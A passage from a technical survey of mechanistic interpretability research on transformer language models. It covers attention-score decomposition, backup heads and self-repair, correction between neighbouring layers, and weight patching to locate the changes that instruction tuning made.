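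Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a significant limitation and give two examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the heads attended there because "Aunt" came before it. The other example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" mainly to features associated with the label "B" and omits the step in which the model recognises 1945 as correct.

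Graphs of this kind work well if attention is not the interesting part of the computation. For many other prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found them "essentially useless".

### Explaining the attention scores

Later work adds the missing step by splitting attention scores into contributions too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a score is linear in the query's state and also linear in the key's state. If each state is a sum of features, multiplying out the two sums gives

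score = Σᵢⱼ (feature i at the query) · W_QK · (feature j at the key) + terms for biases and errors

where W_QK is the head's query-key matrix. In the invented name mover example, one pair of features ("looking for a name" and "is a name") would contribute +4 to both scores. Another pair ("avoid the second name" and "is the second name") would contribute −2 to the score of "John". The method also records which heads carry each connection in the graph, so a researcher can find the scores that matter for it.

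For the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads carrying "B" to the end of the prompt respond to "correct answer" features at the tokens of the right option. The heads tend to attend to these features in any context, but more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features at option B and added them at A or C, and the model's answer changed to match.

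In this example, the model has evaluated the options before the heads select one, and the keys contain the result. The heads use that result to choose which letter to copy. The features for "correct answer" appear to come partly from features that represent 1945 as the end of the war, so the next place to look for the computing components is the option's own tokens. In Chinchilla, by contrast, the information reaches the letter heads through their queries. The two findings are compatible because the state at a letter can't reflect the text after it, while the state at the end of that text can.

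The "Aunt Sally" prompt gave a similar result. Heads move "Sally" to the end of the prompt because the "Sally" token has "name of an aunt or uncle" features. Earlier heads create these features when they connect "Sally" with the title before it. Removing the features from the keys of 3–10% of the heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

Splitting the scores does not fully explain the attention weights. The softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a token can also gain attention because the scores of other tokens fall. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

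Other methods look for a few dimensions that determine where a head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify features that one component writes into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the query-key space into interpretable parts. It applies this to two cases discussed earlier, the heads that filter lists by category and the features that bind the members of a group together, and measures how much of each attention score the parts leave unexplained. Methods like these are the natural next step when a head has a large direct effect and its value-output part only copies.

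### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if they supply most of it. When the direct-effect search was repeated with the name movers removed, heads that had previously contributed little had taken over as the main contributors.

They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. The remaining two attend mainly to the first or the second occurrence of the subject. Both negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less, and head 10.7 began to promote it.

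The name movers' direct effect is much larger than their total effect because backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. The direct effect measures what the name movers contribute in an ordinary run, while the total effect measures how well the model performs without them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these backups to an OR gate, where noising one input doesn't change the output.

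Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads move names in some ordinary text, as well as after damage. When the researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began to move names there too. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, but the name movers usually act first, after which a name is no longer needed. The S-Inhibition heads' signal is still present after the name movers are removed, so the backup heads can select the same name.

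### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. They called the compensation by later attention layers the Hydra effect.

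Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Two different mechanisms can make a total effect smaller than a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a component that contributes x to the output and a later component that responds to it. With x = 2:

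| Later component | Output in the intact network | Output after removing x | Direct contribution of x | Total loss from removing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases x by adding −x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 2 only if x is missing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both rows have the same direct and total effects, but x contributes nothing to the final output in the first row and all of it in the second. An experimenter has to look at the later component's output in the intact network to tell the two cases apart.

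Both mechanisms occurred in Chinchilla. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less after the attention layers that support this answer had lost their effect. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect of the replaced attention layer best explained the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

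The gap between direct and total effects also depends on depth. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they affect the output mainly through later layers. Direct effects dominated in the last layers, since few components come after them.

### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of them. They define

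self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

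Part of the compensation came from the normalisation scale, without any other component responding. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation scales up the remaining contributions, as in the invented example with a logit of 15. Averaged over many layers, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

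Another part of the compensation came from a small number of neurons that normally erase some of what a head has written and erase less when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

These mechanisms make it less likely that models have learned to repair themselves, because some of the compensation is a side effect of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda also note that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, so backup heads are not a general rule.

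Compensation also affects experiments on attention. To change the "Aunt Sally" prediction, Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads, and they suspect that later heads attended to "Sally" when the altered ones no longer did. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

A small total effect is weak evidence about a component's role. If the toy network had a spare MLP that computed V only when M failed, removing M would not change the output, even though M computes V in every ordinary run. A spare copy of C would hide C's role in the same way. Freezing later components during the test prevents them from compensating, but the test then measures only the effect through the paths that are not frozen.

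### Corrections in ordinary runs

Erasure also happens without any intervention, and it may be more common than the studies of self-repair suggested. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions and 0 unrelated ones. Layers further apart show no opposition on average.

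Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down to test whether the later layer responds to it. The reversal grew almost linearly with the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. This resembles self-repair, although they caution that the two may have separate causes.

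The reversal is also selective. They approximated the later layer as linear and found that it cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others by about half. They suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and that the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

If the next layer cancels a component's output, the component's direct contribution can overstate what reaches the logits. Adding up the contributions of neighbouring layers would reveal the cancellation, but ranking components individually would not. It is unclear how much this matters for the heads that copy answers, because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layer outputs rather than effects on particular logits. The reversals are also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, before most heads with large direct effects. They are absent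 in GPT-2, so they don't explain the behaviour of GPT-2's name movers.

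## Swapping weights instead of activations

Every test so far changes a model's internal states. These tests show what information is present and used during a run, but not which weights produced it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to resist wrong answers suggested in the prompt. On prompts where only the trained model was right, copying one of its residual stream states at layer 26 into the base model recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. The weights responsible for the gain could be anywhere in the layers before that state.

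A head's output depends on its weights and its inputs, and training may have changed those inputs by changing any earlier layer. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue that activation patching therefore can't distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that passes on earlier results. They transplant weights instead of activations, so the transplanted weights act on inputs that the base model computed itself.

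### A toy network before and after training

Suppose training completes the toy network, in which M computes V = a XOR b and C copies V to position 3. Before training, an unfinished M always outputs 0, and an unfinished C always delivers 0. The prompt is always (1, 0), so the trained network's logit difference is +2 and the base network's is −2. The table shows how much of this gap an experimenter closes by copying one output, or one component's weights, from the trained network into the base network.

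| Changed by training | M's output | C's output | M's weights | C's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Only C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If training changed only M, transplanting weights distinguishes M from C, while copying their outputs does not. If training changed only C, transplanting weights attributes the whole effect to C, even though C only copies and M still computes V as it did before training. A weight transplant therefore locates what training changed, which may be a computing component or a relay. If training changed both, neither transplant works alone, but the two together close the whole gap.

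### Weight patching step by step

Sun and colleagues used weight patching to study how models learn to follow instructions. They chose six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing in capital letters. Their main pair of models was Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version.

An open-ended answer has no single correct token, so they measured recovery with a direction in the residual stream:

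1. Run the tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. At each layer, average the difference between the two states at one chosen position. This gives one direction per layer.
2. Add each direction to the base model's state at that layer, and keep the direction that best restores instruction following. The default layer for the 3B model was 17 of 28.
3. Run both models on the same prompt, including the instruction, and measure how similar each model's state at that layer and position is to the direction.
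4. Copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and leave all other weights unchanged.
5. Run the altered base model on the same prompt and measure the similarity again.
6. Undo the transplant and repeat for the next component.

The score of component c is

score(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

where F is the similarity to the direction, and "base with c" is the base model with the tuned weights of c. Like the patching effect, the score divides the gain by the full gap, which here is the gap between the two models.

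The components were single attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copied the weights that determine when it activates and the weights that determine what it writes. For a head, they copied only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their key and value weights.

They compared this with activation patching on the same prompt, copying a component's output from the tuned model into the base model and calculating recovery with the same formula.

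### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked middle-layer heads and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching ranked early-layer neurons highest. Sun and colleagues then removed or transplanted groups of top-ranked components and measured how well the model followed the instruction.

Removing a few of the top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Relays would be expected to produce this pattern, because the tuned model depends on them but they have no new signal to pass on in the base model. These heads also attend much more to the instruction than their counterparts in the base model. Removing the top-ranked early neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour.

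The result for the heads has other possible explanations. A head that computes something new from inputs that training also changed would show the same pattern, because the base model does not supply those inputs. The transplants also left out the heads' key and value weights, so they may have missed some of the changes training made to them.

The early neurons seem to work together. Removing a fairly small set made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Sun and colleagues found many of the same neurons when they ranked neurons only by the weights that control their activation, but ranking by output weights alone worked much less well. This suggests that training mainly changed when these neurons respond.

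Most of the neuron rankings are estimates based on gradients. Transplanting neurons one at a time took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model, compared with less than half a minute for the estimates. The estimated and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the 3B model, but only by 53% in an 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. Estimates also determined which neurons to include in the group transplants, but the results of those transplants are not estimates, because they used the actual weights.

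### Tracing back from the heads

If the middle-layer heads relay a signal from the early neurons, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to the same neurons. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, Sun and colleagues estimated which earlier neurons' weight changes most affect the head's input in the direction that matters for the score, and kept the top 200. The table gives the share of these neurons that weight patching had also identified, averaged over the six tasks.

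| Model | Best head | Average of best 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 51% | 37% |

In the 3B model, the average over all 20 heads ranged from 25% for avoiding commas to 51% for capital letters. Each layer of this model has 8,192 neurons, so randomly chosen sets would hardly overlap.

However, the two lists are not independent, because both are computed by multiplying the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same similarity score. Some overlap is therefore built into the method. A stronger test would transplant the early neurons while freezing the heads at their base-model outputs. If the heads are the relays, most of the recovery should disappear.

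### The meaning of "source"

Sun and colleagues call the early neurons "candidate source-side carriers" and say that "source" depends on the two models being compared and on the size of the components. Weights that training left unchanged always score zero, however much they contribute. For example, the base model can already write capital letters, so the neurons found by weight patching might only trigger that ability. Sun and colleagues accept this restriction because their goal is to study the parameter difference between two models, not to explain either model completely.

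The score also depends on one extracted direction. The study covers only six IFEval tasks because the directions for the others were too weak to analyze reliably. Sun and colleagues describe the direction as a practical criterion that other studies could replace. They found similar rankings whether or not they used separate data to extract the direction and to test components.

The transplants restored behaviour as well as the direction, which is a better answer to this concern. When Sun and colleagues transplanted only the top 5% of heads and neurons, the base model regained a substantial part of its ability to follow instructions. Components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. But the score can still miss changes that affect behaviour without passing through the chosen direction.

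Finally, a transplanted neuron acts through all the base model's later layers. Its score can include calculations that those layers perform, so a high score doesn't show that the neuron's own output contains the recovered signal. Early neurons also have more layers after them that can amplify their effect. Copied outputs, by contrast, accumulate the changes from all earlier layers, which favours later components. The methods may therefore cause part of the difference in depth between the two rankings. In Sun and colleagues' account, middle-layer heads do combine and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. Freezing the later components during a transplant would show how much each neuron contributes without them.

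### Weights that need other changed weights

A transplant into the base model can also underestimate what a component does in the tuned model. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by splitting models at roughly 60% of their depth and combining the state from either model's early layers with either model's late layers. At the first token where the two models' predictions differed, he measured the logit of the tuned model's predicted token minus that of the base model's.

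| Early layers | Gain from replacing base late layers with tuned ones |
|---|---|
| Base model | +0.76 logits |
| Tuned model | +2.44 logits |

These are averages over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Inserting the tuned late layers only into the base model would show less than a third of the effect they have in the tuned model. Weight patching has the same limitation because it also starts from the base model.

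How much the late layers depend on the tuned early layers varies with training. In OpenMath2, a model tuned for mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits on maths prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. To isolate one possible cause, Zhou trained two versions of a model to give identical responses, one to ordinary requests for a format, such as JSON, and the other to meaningless codes. Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the tuned early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

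A low weight-patching score is therefore weak evidence that training made no important change to a component. Putting base weights into the tuned model, one component at a time, would test whether the tuned model depends on each component's change.

### Related tests on other abilities

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar difference in depth with another method. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Post-training made their answers worse on average. For two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, he combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The results suggested that the change came from weights in the early layers. He also patched states between checkpoints, and patching the positions after the text transferred the change when done at layers from the middle of the model onwards.

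However, the early layers are not always the source. Post-training improved several models' answers when Laubrock asked them whether negated statements were true, and the weights responsible for the improvement were in the middle layers.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separated the processing of a prompt from the generation of an answer by copying the stored keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, between base models and their fine-tuned versions. The experiments covered 12 behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the base model with the stored keys and values. Skills such as turning text into structured records mostly did not, because they needed the tuned weights during generation.

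For the habits, the tuned weights are needed mainly to process the prompt, after which the base model can produce the behaviour. This makes it more plausible that some of the neurons found by weight patching trigger existing abilities. But the division depends on how the model was trained, since models tuned with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their own stored keys and values.

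To apply weight transplants to facts, Nief and colleagues trained four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then used the trained weights only while the model processed certain tokens. Using them at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the trained model's performance, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places alone was enough.

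Nief and colleagues then examined the last token, starting from a model that had learned the sentence pattern but not the facts in the required direction. In Gemma and Llama, transplanting the attention output weights and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. Late MLPs can therefore help retrieve a newly trained fact, whereas the earlier experiments on factual recall mainly implicated MLPs at the subject and later attention. The results may not apply to facts learned in pretraining. The mixed models also sometimes favoured common words such as "the", so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens.
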